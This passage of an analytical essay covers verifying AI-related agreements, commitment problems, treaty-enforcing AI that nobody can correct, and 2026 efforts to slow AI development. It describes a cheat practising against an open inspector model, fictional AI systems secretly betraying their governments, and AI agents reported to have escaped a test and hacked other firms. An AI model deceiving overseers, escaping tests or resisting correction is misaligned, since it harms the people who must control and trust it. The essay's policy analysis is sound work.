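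There are also many more places to check for decisions handed to AI than there are large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, while any office with an internet connection can hand over decisions.

The parties could make compliance easier to check by choosing a promise that leaves evidence. For example, they might require officials to record their own decision, with reasons, before they see the AI's. An inspector can check which entry came first far more reliably than whether an official was really in charge. Officials could still consult another AI system on their phones first, so the rule would help most where they want to keep making decisions themselves and need protection from pressure to stop.

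### Who inspects the inspector

Davidson tried to describe a world in which leaders fail to prevent a transfer of power, and one of the obstacles was circular. For country 1's AI to confirm that country 2's AI will keep a commitment, it has to examine all the training data and code, in case someone has hidden or faked something. Country 2 refuses because the inspector might pass its secrets to country 1. Country 2 could agree if it examined the inspector first, but country 1 would then have the same objection. In his scenario, the two countries never set up a joint project to train an AI system.

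The two sides could use an inspector that belongs to neither. A commenter on *Auditor in a box* suggested five models from five firms in five countries, with a gate that passes on only what a majority agrees to, so at least three would have to collude to smuggle anything out. A panel could also reduce honest mistakes. If each model wrongly clears a cheat 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will do so about 6 per cent of the time. But models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and a panel is no better than a single model against planted text that fools all five.

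The two countries could instead build an inspector together, but that is the kind of joint project Davidson's countries failed to agree on. They could also adopt an existing model that anyone can download and examine, but a cheat could then practise on its own copy until it found text that reliably fooled the inspector. Keeping the model secret would prevent this but revive the suspicion that it works for whoever made it. The same commenter noted that such a model could leak a secret by raising a false alarm only if the inspected party was using a particular technique. Scher and Thiergart think an AI inspector that both sides trusted would be very useful, but say it depends on favourable developments in AI.

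Cankaya's design avoids the need for a shared inspector by letting each side bring its own:

1. Devices on the data centre's network cables turn everything that passes into short codes called *hashes*. Nobody can work back from a hash to the data, but any change to the data would produce a different hash. Only the hashes go to the other side.
2. Later, the other side picks some of the hashes at random, and the inspected state has to produce the data behind them.
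3. The data go into a sealed room at the inspected state's own site, where each side has a computer that it trusts. Both computers rerun the job and check it against the rules.
4. A result leaves the room only if the two computers agree, and the inspected state sees everything that goes out.

The two sides then have to jointly examine only simple physical parts, such as the glass fibres that split a signal so that both receive it. Cankaya chose this approach because nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Other researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without changing its visible layout. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a method for the first step.

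If a state cheated, its own computer would presumably always clear it. The other side would never receive a report of a violation, but it would learn that the two computers had disagreed, which would start an investigation. This can work if honest disagreements are rare, as they should be when both computers rerun the same calculation. But two honest inspectors could often disagree about whether an official really made a decision, so a disagreement caused by cheating might not stand out. The design therefore suits limits on computing much better than promises about human authority.

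States can also begin with human inspectors, who can start work before anyone has verified an AI system. They could count the chips, seal the rooms and install the recording devices, and the parties could add AI inspectors as they learned to trust them. The inspected state would still have to let foreigners in, and the rest of the design is useless if its government refuses.

These methods don't fully answer Davidson's original question of whether another country's AI will keep a commitment in future, because hashes and reruns only show what a system has already done. Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI systems that refuse to break international agreements. They think a few years of work could probably achieve this with the systems of 2024, but they expect it could be as hard as alignment for much more capable ones.

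## Making agreements binding, and the cost of letting AI enforce them

A *commitment problem* arises when a mutually good deal fails because one party will later have reason to break it. Inspectors can tell a government what its rival is doing today, but not what the rival will do in five years, when it may gain more by breaking the agreement. Both parties can know everything about each other, sincerely want the deal, and still be right to expect it to collapse. An AI system that enforced the deal might solve this problem, but only if neither party could call off the enforcement.

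### Why good deals collapse

Suppose state A wants to annex its neighbour B, whose land is worth $20 trillion to whoever holds it. Both know that A has a 90% chance of winning a war and that fighting would cost each side $1 trillion. War is therefore worth $17 trillion to A (0.9 × 20 − 1) and $1 trillion to B (0.1 × 20 − 1). They could avoid the cost of fighting by holding a lottery for the land, with A given a 90% chance of winning. The lottery is worth $18 trillion to A and $2 trillion to B, so both prefer it to war.

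But if B wins the draw, A has nothing and can still start a war worth $17 trillion to it, so it attacks. B then keeps its land only if it wins both the draw and the war, so its chance of losing rises from 90 to 99 per cent. Taking part in the draw is worth only $0.1 trillion to B, so B would do better to fight at the start. B could instead offer to surrender for $2 trillion, but A would then rule B and could take the money back.

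Dividing the land would work better. If A got nine tenths of it, A would have $18 trillion, which is more than the $17 trillion that a war over all the land would be worth to A. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that, under broad conditions, both sides would prefer some settlement to war, because war wastes something they could have shared. The settlement needs no enforcer as long as each side has at least as much as it could expect to get by fighting. AI could upset the settlement by changing how much each side could expect to get from a war.

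Suppose two evenly matched states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 point a year. Each values a point next year at 0.9 of a point now, so holding the whole prize for ever is worth 10 points. Each would lose half a point by fighting, so war is worth 4.5 to each, less than the 5 each would get from sharing the prize equally for ever. But A is about to deploy AI that will permanently raise its chance of winning to 90 per cent. From next year, B could expect only half a point from a war, so A would have no reason to leave it more than that. Even if A gave B the entire prize this year, B would get 1 point now and the equivalent of 0.45 afterwards, so B does better to attack immediately for an expected 4.5.

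In Fearon's account, the declining state fights because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect the rising state ever to attack. German leaders worried in 1914 that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks nobody could have enforced the promise, so it wasn't worth proposing. He doesn't think this fear caused the First World War by itself, though it made Berlin more willing to risk war.

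*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to the race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. It claims that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state achieves superintelligence. Powell (2006) argues that Fearon's different kinds of commitment problem share one basic mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. If so, a slower or more even spread of AI could make agreements easier to keep without an enforcer.

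A state pulling ahead may gain by giving away some of its new strength, since this could keep a rival from attacking it. Fearon compares this to the old practice by which great powers that gained territory let their rivals gain some too. A country leading in AI could share chips or models. But transfers can also make the problem worse. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. A country asked to hand over chips as a gesture of goodwill might refuse for the same reason.

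### Whether leaders really face the same choice many times

Davidson expects leaders to keep their agreements mainly because they will have to deal with each other again. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he calls their situation "very likely an iterated prisoners dilemma", one that the same players face repeatedly, so each can threaten to punish the other for breaking the deal.

In the two-firm game, let T be what a firm earns in a round by handing over decisions alone, R what each earns if both keep people in charge, and P what each earns if both hand over. Suppose each firm threatens that if the other hands over even once, it will hand over for ever. The *discount factor* δ is how much a firm values a point in the next round compared with a point now. The firm compares two streams of earnings:

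- Keeping the agreement: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)
- Breaking it: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the original payoffs (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1), the discount factor has to be at least 1/3, which most firms would easily meet. If better AI raised T, the reward for handing over alone, to 9, the minimum would rise to 3/4.

The discount factor also depends on how likely a next round is. A firm might value next year's profits at 95 per cent of this year's but see only a 70 per cent chance that the rivalry will still exist. Its discount factor is then about 0.67, which is above the 0.33 needed in the first case but below the 0.75 needed in the second. Slow detection raises these thresholds. If a firm can cheat for three rounds before its rival notices, δ³ has to reach the original threshold, so the discount factor must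 be at least 0.69 in the first case and 0.91 in the second.

The threat fails completely if handing over alone also ends the rival's power to retaliate. A firm that drives its only competitor out of business earns 4 in every later round instead of 3, so no amount of patience makes it keep the agreement. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting every day for years doesn't help them, because whoever is shot can't retaliate.

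Sometimes both sides can see in advance when the threat of punishment will stop working. If they know that one of them will be too strong to punish from 2030, they expect the agreement to end then whatever they do. That leaves nothing to deter a breach in 2029, so they can't rely on the agreement in 2028 either.

Davidson's argument works well for firms that decide every year how much routine management to hand over, provided they can reverse the decision and their competitors survive it. It is much weaker for automated armies or superintelligence, where one successful breach could decide the outcome permanently. Leaders could try to restore the repeated game by moving in small steps, so that each side risks little at a time. That works only if no single step gives a decisive advantage, and when the technology is moving fast, leaders may not know which step would.

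### From automatic contracts to treaty-enforcing AI

Where the threat of retaliation is too weak, the parties need something else to enforce the deal. The simplest automatic enforcer is a program that holds money. Each firm could deposit 2 points, which the program would pay to the other firm if an agreed inspector reported a handover. A firm that broke the deal would then gain 1 extra point but lose its 2-point deposit. If handing over alone yielded 9 points, however, the extra gain would be 6, so the deposit would have to be more than 6 points, which is what a firm earns in two rounds of cooperation. Deposits would not stop a state from trying to conquer its rival, because the program can take only what it already holds and no state could deposit enough to outweigh the gain from conquest.

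States could also build their promises into the AI systems that carry out their orders. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that obey their government except where an order would breach a designated treaty. Such an agent would run supply lines or analyse intelligence, but it would refuse to attack the other side's power grid if the treaty forbade it. A state's rival might need less intrusive monitoring because the state's agents would refuse forbidden orders. Unresolved legal and technical problems include how an agent should interpret a vague clause and whether a state is responsible for what its agents do.

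These agents bind a government only if it can't retrain them or give the same order to agents without the restriction. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by a forecasting group, describes a more drastic arrangement that would prevent both:

1. The leading AI systems of the United States and China jointly design a new system, Consensus-1. Its primary goal is to enforce a treaty between them, "taking precedence over any future orders or retraining attempts".
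2. They also design chips that can run nothing else.
3. Both countries replace their old chips under international monitoring and at the same pace, so that neither gains by stopping halfway.
4. Once Consensus-1 runs on most of the chips in both countries, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war.

The AI Futures Project gives the example of a country that breaks the deal when the replacement is 30 per cent complete. That country would have to fight the replaced 30 per cent of its own infrastructure as well as everything its rival has. Hidden data centres would matter less than they do in ordinary arms control, because a cheating country's own infrastructure would search for them. The group concludes that neither side would need to trust the other.

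But each side would also have to trust that its own AI system negotiated for it honestly, that the finished enforcer has the goals specified in its design, and that the new chips can't run anything else. Both governments would have to accept how Consensus-1 interprets the treaty in situations nobody foresaw, since they couldn't correct it afterwards.

The first of these assumptions fails in both of the scenario's endings. In one, the AI systems of both countries are misaligned, and the treaty is a private compromise between them. Consensus-1 inherits their goals and eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the American system is aligned, but the Chinese one is misaligned and secretly betrays its own government in return for a share of the resources in space. The public treaty hides this deal, and the mechanism that enforces the treaty also enforces the deal. The Chinese government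 checks that the Americans are replacing their chips as promised, but the checks don't help because the danger lies in the enforcer it helped to build. Both endings are fiction, so they aren't evidence of how likely such a betrayal is.

The AI Futures Project says that nobody could build such an enforcer today, but that designing one would be easy once researchers had solved superintelligence alignment. More recently, the group has advised slowing down first. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), its member Daniel Kokotajlo argues for replacing the AI race with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, partly to give researchers time to solve alignment.

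### An enforcer that nobody can call off

Keeping the peace through Consensus-1 would transfer power to it, since neither government could overrule it once it ran on most of their chips. The design depends on this. If either government could call Consensus-1 off, whichever had grown stronger would do so as soon as it wanted to break the treaty. The weaker government would expect this and might not sign. If both had to agree to call it off, the weaker one would have more protection, but neither could correct a mistake that benefited the other.

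The enforcer also has to be stronger than whoever it restrains. When Davidson tried to imagine why leaders might fail to coordinate, one reason he gave was that strong commitments would require them to hand "full military power" to AI, and people would still be wary of that. Their caution seems reasonable. Seizing a deposit may be enough to restrain a firm, but restraining a state with a large army may require the ability to defeat that army. An AI system with that ability could use it for purposes unrelated to the treaty.

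People already bind themselves with constitutions that are hard to change. But judges, officers and voters have to carry these out, and enough of them can refuse if the results become terrible. An AI enforcer that runs its own machines doesn't depend on their cooperation. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that decision-makers could write a constitution, align an AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) to enforce it, and give the AGI the power to do so. The author isn't very confident that this will happen, but expects the effects to be extremely persistent if it does. Any mistakes in the constitution could then last as long as the rest of it.

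Waiting until people understand more would reduce that risk, but some deals become impossible once people know who has won. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) compares these deals to insurance, which a householder and an insurer can agree on only before lightning strikes. Two states that don't know which of them will lead in AI could both gain by promising to share the benefits, but once one has won, it has nothing to gain from such a promise. These deals also need enforcement the most, because the winner has to keep its promise when it is strongest.

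How much power people give up depends on what the AI enforcer can do. An enforcer that could only disable chips running a forbidden training job would leave governments in control of their armies, budgets and laws. Governments might be able to tolerate its mistakes, or at worst build new chips. But a determined state could also build new chips to cheat, so the agreement would be weaker.

### Appeals, expiry dates and shared keys

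Governments could enforce an agreement themselves, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes in a draft agreement against developing superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), states would begin with measures such as sanctions and restrictions on assets, and could carry out narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities involved if other methods failed. People would decide each time whether to act, so they would give no power to an AI enforcer. But a government might well be too afraid to act when the facility belonged to a nuclear power, and a state planning to cheat would take that into account.

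The other designs let an AI system enforce the agreement but allow people to intervene. A panel of human judges could hear appeals against its decisions. Suppose breaking a pact is worth 10 points, the penalty is 40, and the panel wrongly cancels half of all justified penalties. Inspectors would then have to catch half the cheats to deter cheating, instead of a quarter. Appeals can also take months, and if the enforcer has to wait for the verdict, a cheat can use that time to finish what it was doing. The enforcer could act first and compensate a state that won its appeal, but compensation wouldn't help a state if the enforcer had switched off its air defences during a crisis.

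An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last. Under *Article III* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty, a human official could immediately tighten certain limits on AI development if delay posed a security risk. The changes would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved them. An AI enforcer's decisions, or its whole mandate, could lapse in the same way.

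The expiry date has to come late enough to protect the side that expects to grow weaker. In the earlier example, B would attack at once because A's chance of winning was about to rise to 90 per cent. If an enforcer guaranteed an equal split for n years and then switched off, B could expect

5 − 4.5 × 0.9^n

Attacking now is worth 4.5 to B, so B would accept only a guarantee of at least 21 years. A ten-year guarantee would be worth about 3.4. A could shorten the period by giving B more than half in the early years. But if AI is improving quickly, even a few years may be a long time to have an enforcer that nobody can correct.

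With shared keys, people can change or stop the enforcer only if enough of the key holders agree. Suppose each holder would turn the key with a probability of 80 per cent if the enforcer were faulty, and 10 per cent if it were working properly but the holder wanted to escape the agreement. If they decide independently, the results are:

| Keys needed to stop the enforcer | Chance of stopping a faulty enforcer | Chance of stopping a sound one |
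|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 96% | 19% |
| Both of two | 64% | 1% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 3% |

Adding a third key holder is a weaker compromise than it looks, because the rivals don't decide independently. If a fault favours one of them, that rival will refuse to turn its key, and the third holder will decide alone. Both rivals would therefore have a reason to bribe or threaten the third holder. An enforcer that was good at persuasion could also try to influence the holders directly. And the keys are useless if another copy of the enforcer is running somewhere they don't reach.

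*Freeing Thucydides* suggests that very capable AI systems could hold a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) in joint custody, or train a successor together. It acknowledges that someone could secretly sabotage a jointly trained successor, and that every method of verification needs verifying too. It argues that verification only has to be good enough for the agreement, not perfect. That is reasonable for a deal whose failure would be serious but survivable, but people deciding whether to give up their last means of stopping an enforcer have reason to ask for much stronger verification.

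All three designs make the agreement less reliable because people can intervene when somebody wants to break it. They suit agreements where the other parties could recover from a breach and respond. If one breach could be decisive, the parties may have to choose between an agreement that might fail and an enforcer they can't stop.

### When formal authority outlasts real authority

Governments can give up power by relying on AI advice, even if they never sign a treaty or build an enforcer. In one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI system called Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations. Losing access to it would feel disabling, and those who refuse to use it fall behind rivals who do. In the other ending, diplomats at a summit between the United States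 and China consult AI systems through earpieces and laptops. The AI systems steer the talks on both sides, though the formalities continue as usual.

In the comments on Davidson's notes, Jan Kulveit made a similar point with his example of the British tax authority, which still works in the king's name. He questioned why Davidson expected formal power to keep turning into real power, and argued that the person nominally in charge of a state or large company is often closer to its servant than its principal. An AI system aligned to the institution might therefore put the institution's interests ahead of its leaders'.

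The commenter who objected that English kings lost their power through violence argued that later British kings gave up the rest peacefully because they had seen what happened to kings who didn't. By then, American colonists had rebelled over taxes and French revolutionaries had beheaded Louis XVI. The equivalent for AI would be violent takeovers in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in others, which the commenter considered much closer to the traditional picture of an AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

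The objection weakens the monarchy as an example of power being lost unnoticed, although the titles and ceremonies still outlasted the power. Violence was necessary partly because the kings wanted to keep their powers and had soldiers to defend them. A minister who trusts her AI adviser more than her own judgement may not want to resist.

Another commenter pointed out that medieval kings were weaker than their titles suggested. The lords put up with a king because his court settled their disputes with relatively little bloodshed, and they could remove him if he became unpopular enough. When kings later gained the absolute power they had long claimed, they lost this justification. This is a closer parallel to a treaty-enforcing AI than the modern monarchy is, because the lords needed someone to enforce their agreements and were safe with him only while they could remove him.

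Davidson argues that handing over decisions doesn't necessarily mean losing control. In his view, people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI system could increase "our effective control of the situation". A health minister in an epidemic, for example, might want to save as many lives as possible without closing schools. If she makes every decision herself, she may be too slow and achieve neither aim. With an AI delegate that follows thousands of local outbreaks, she could achieve both while making fewer decisions herself.

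She would have more control in the sense that results matched her wishes, if the delegate really shared them. But she might not be able to stop it, which matters most if it is wrong about what she wants or she changes her mind. As long as she can take the decisions back, she can try the delegate, watch the results and correct it. If she can't, she needs evidence in advance that it will serve her well in situations neither of them has met. Davidson also sets a high standard, since his argument is about AI that we have strong evidence is deeply aligned. Without such evidence, he would want a human to be the ultimate owner of any company run entirely by AI. But ownership is a formal right, and Kulveit's example illustrates how formal rights can stop giving people real control.

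Davidson also suggests that, in the worst case, leaders could shelter in a bunker or have their brains scanned while their AI delegates competed on their behalf, and take control of the delegates' resources afterwards. By then the delegates would have run the economy and the armies for years, and the leaders would be unable to force them to give anything back, so the plan depends entirely on the delegates still being willing to do so.

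## What blocked the attempts to slow AI development in 2026

The race between AI developers in 2026 came close to testing the coordination argument. Only a few companies build the most capable systems, several of their leaders said they wanted a slower pace, and every company had AI that could have helped it draft terms, bargain or check promises. By early December, outside evaluators had begun work with two of the companies, and the United States and China had opened talks about AI. But no two companies or governments had announced an agreement to slow down.

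A slower pace would not by itself keep power with people, though it would give them longer to choose which decisions to hand over.

### Promises that depended on rivals

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it dropped the promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models improve. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company far ahead can pause for a while and still be first, but one level with its rivals may lose customers to them, as in the two-firm game. Anthropic's rivals had not agreed to pause with it, so there were no shared terms to verify or enforce.

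Anthropic did hold back its Mythos model from February to June. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that this probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The estimate is his own, and a company can keep training its next model while it withholds the current one.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which soon had more than 1,200 signatures. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow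 AI*). They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

OpenAI responded in similar terms. In a statement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said that "at some point in the future" AI development might speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. A company can believe that and still train at full speed. Competitors had no agreement on who would slow down, when, or by how much, and they could all support the request because doing so didn't require one.

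### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI did stop some training. After its AI agents escaped from a test in July and hacked other companies, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. In September it paused training of its latest models, a pause the Associated Press linked to agents that had probed US government websites. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

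Neither company stopped because of an agreement. OpenAI was worried about its own systems and could decide on its own how long to wait. Its pauses count against the claim in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that a company does better by advancing than by holding back, whatever its competitors do. A company that fears what its own model may soon do can gain by pausing even if its rivals continue, but this reason to pause ends once it believes it has fixed the problem.

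### Amodei's proposal and the replies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of misaligned agents could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
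2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Neither reply fully endorsed the plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted. Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a model can help build its successor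 without being released.

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support. The likely reason is that competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. A government could exempt the companies or set the limit itself, and Davidson had relied on governments' power over companies when he argued that coordination would not be too hard. But Donald Trump refused to support the companies' plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins".

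China had its own reasons to refuse. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China during any slowdown. In effect, he was offering China a slowdown in which it would stay behind. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance. An AI mediator could have told Amodei that China would dislike these terms, but someone would still have had to offer better ones.

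Other critics distrusted the source of the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Even if Amodei was sincere, limiting everyone's speed would tend to protect whichever company was ahead when the limit began, so companies further behind would have reason to ask for something in return for accepting it.

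### Evaluators inside the companies

More than 100 researchers and others soon set out what would make such evaluators credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, for AI companies not to own them or do other significant business with them, and for payment not to depend on what they find.

Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Reuters reported this, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes how Anthropic later became more open. In October it gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal systems. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger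 thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms. The main arrangements were:

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | It can't see customer data or model architecture, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | It needs approval to publish |
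| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | A broader assessment still awaits agreement |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It has six weeks and can't publish results about internal-only models |
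| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's position at Anthropic comes much closer to the September pledge than any evaluator's position at OpenAI. METR can publicly challenge a redaction, and Anthropic can't veto its findings. None of the four assessments at OpenAI covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, though thezvi calls checking this the evaluators' primary function. An outside researcher told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

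The work has already produced an outside estimate of the speed of AI development, which anyone negotiating a speed limit would want. In November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported.

Evaluators had no limit on the pace of AI development to check companies against, and a company that had not promised a particular pace faced no penalty for speeding up. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development.

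A coordination tool might have helped most in the dispute over trade secrets. An AI inspector that forgets what it reads could have given the companies less reason to limit access. But it would still have had to judge whether safety practices were good enough, and Rowstron's prototype was inconsistent on such questions.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with Trump. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results. The accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely".

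That wording suits companies that want to avoid accidents, and they could all sign because none of them had to slow down. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Even as a safety agreement, the accord is hard to enforce. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it has no legal force. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord allows that governments might later write these steps into law. It also had some effect, since both Anthropic and OpenAI cited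 it when they announced their evaluators.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in late September to start what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

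US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He said they also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A warning channel was an easy place to begin because both states can gain from it without giving up anything that might help them win.

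The two leaders met again in China in November. Bessent had said the two sides would advance the dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, but it is unclear whether officials held a formal session. After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. This was the year's most ambitious promise, and it bears directly on whether states hand control of their armed forces to AI systems. But no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

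Without a text, neither side can say what would break the promise. For example, an officer who approves a machine's targets every four seconds could count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless states define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The two governments apparently share an aim, so they could still work out terms and then look for ways to verify compliance.

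They have made no comparable promise about the pace of development. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

### Anthropic slows down by itself

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, and promised not to use a new one for research on more capable successors until 14 days after training it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that Congress regulate the whole industry and set a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

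Amodei's own rule sets a shorter wait than the law he asked for, which fits the logic of the two-firm game, because a company can accept a longer wait if its rivals have to wait too. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capabilities, and finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. The proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days if each wait delayed the next model by its full length. The delay might well be shorter, because staff could keep working on the next model with older AI systems.

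Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up about half of a three-month lead. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It had probably planned those releases long before, so they don't prove that it was exploiting the delay. Anthropic had also released new models on 9 November.

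Tech Trenches goes a little too far in objecting that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, on the grounds that the company alone knew the original date and decides when it is ready to begin. METR's staff could presumably tell when the training starts, and Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month in a filing where false statements carry legal risk. Rivals deciding whether to slow down in return would still want firmer evidence, and they would want to know how Anthropic distinguishes safety research, which the 14-day rule exempts, from research that makes models more capable.

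### The case against a general slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had held back one of its models over safety and security, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If companies already stop when they find a problem, a general agreement would mostly burden those that haven't found one. OpenAI's pauses support his argument, because the company paused without a treaty.

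His argument works best for harm that falls on the company that caused it. A developer whose agents hack other firms can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. It has much less reason to hold back if the danger comes from the whole industry moving too fast for anyone to keep control, since its own delay would barely reduce that danger.

Trump calls AI "almost completely good" and says rules could destroy its potential, though he accepts that people have to watch it. On this view, a slowdown would also delay medicines and economic growth. Amodei partly agrees, and considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first.

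The coordination argument depends partly on whether Trump would refuse even a deal that was certain to hold. If he refuses because he thinks China would cheat, better verification could change his mind. But if he wants the United States to win, proof that both countries had slowed down equally would not satisfy him. His public remarks suggest that he wants to win, though a negotiator might say the same things to get better terms. According to Alberto, Altman hinted that a deal could earn Trump the Nobel Peace Prize, which could give him an incentive to sign even if he were reluctant.

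Some opponents also fear the people who would run a slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that Amodei thinks a lot about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would control the off switch. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write rules that keep smaller ones out. Evaluators could publish evidence of favouritism, but this would not remove the officials' power.

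### What AI contributed

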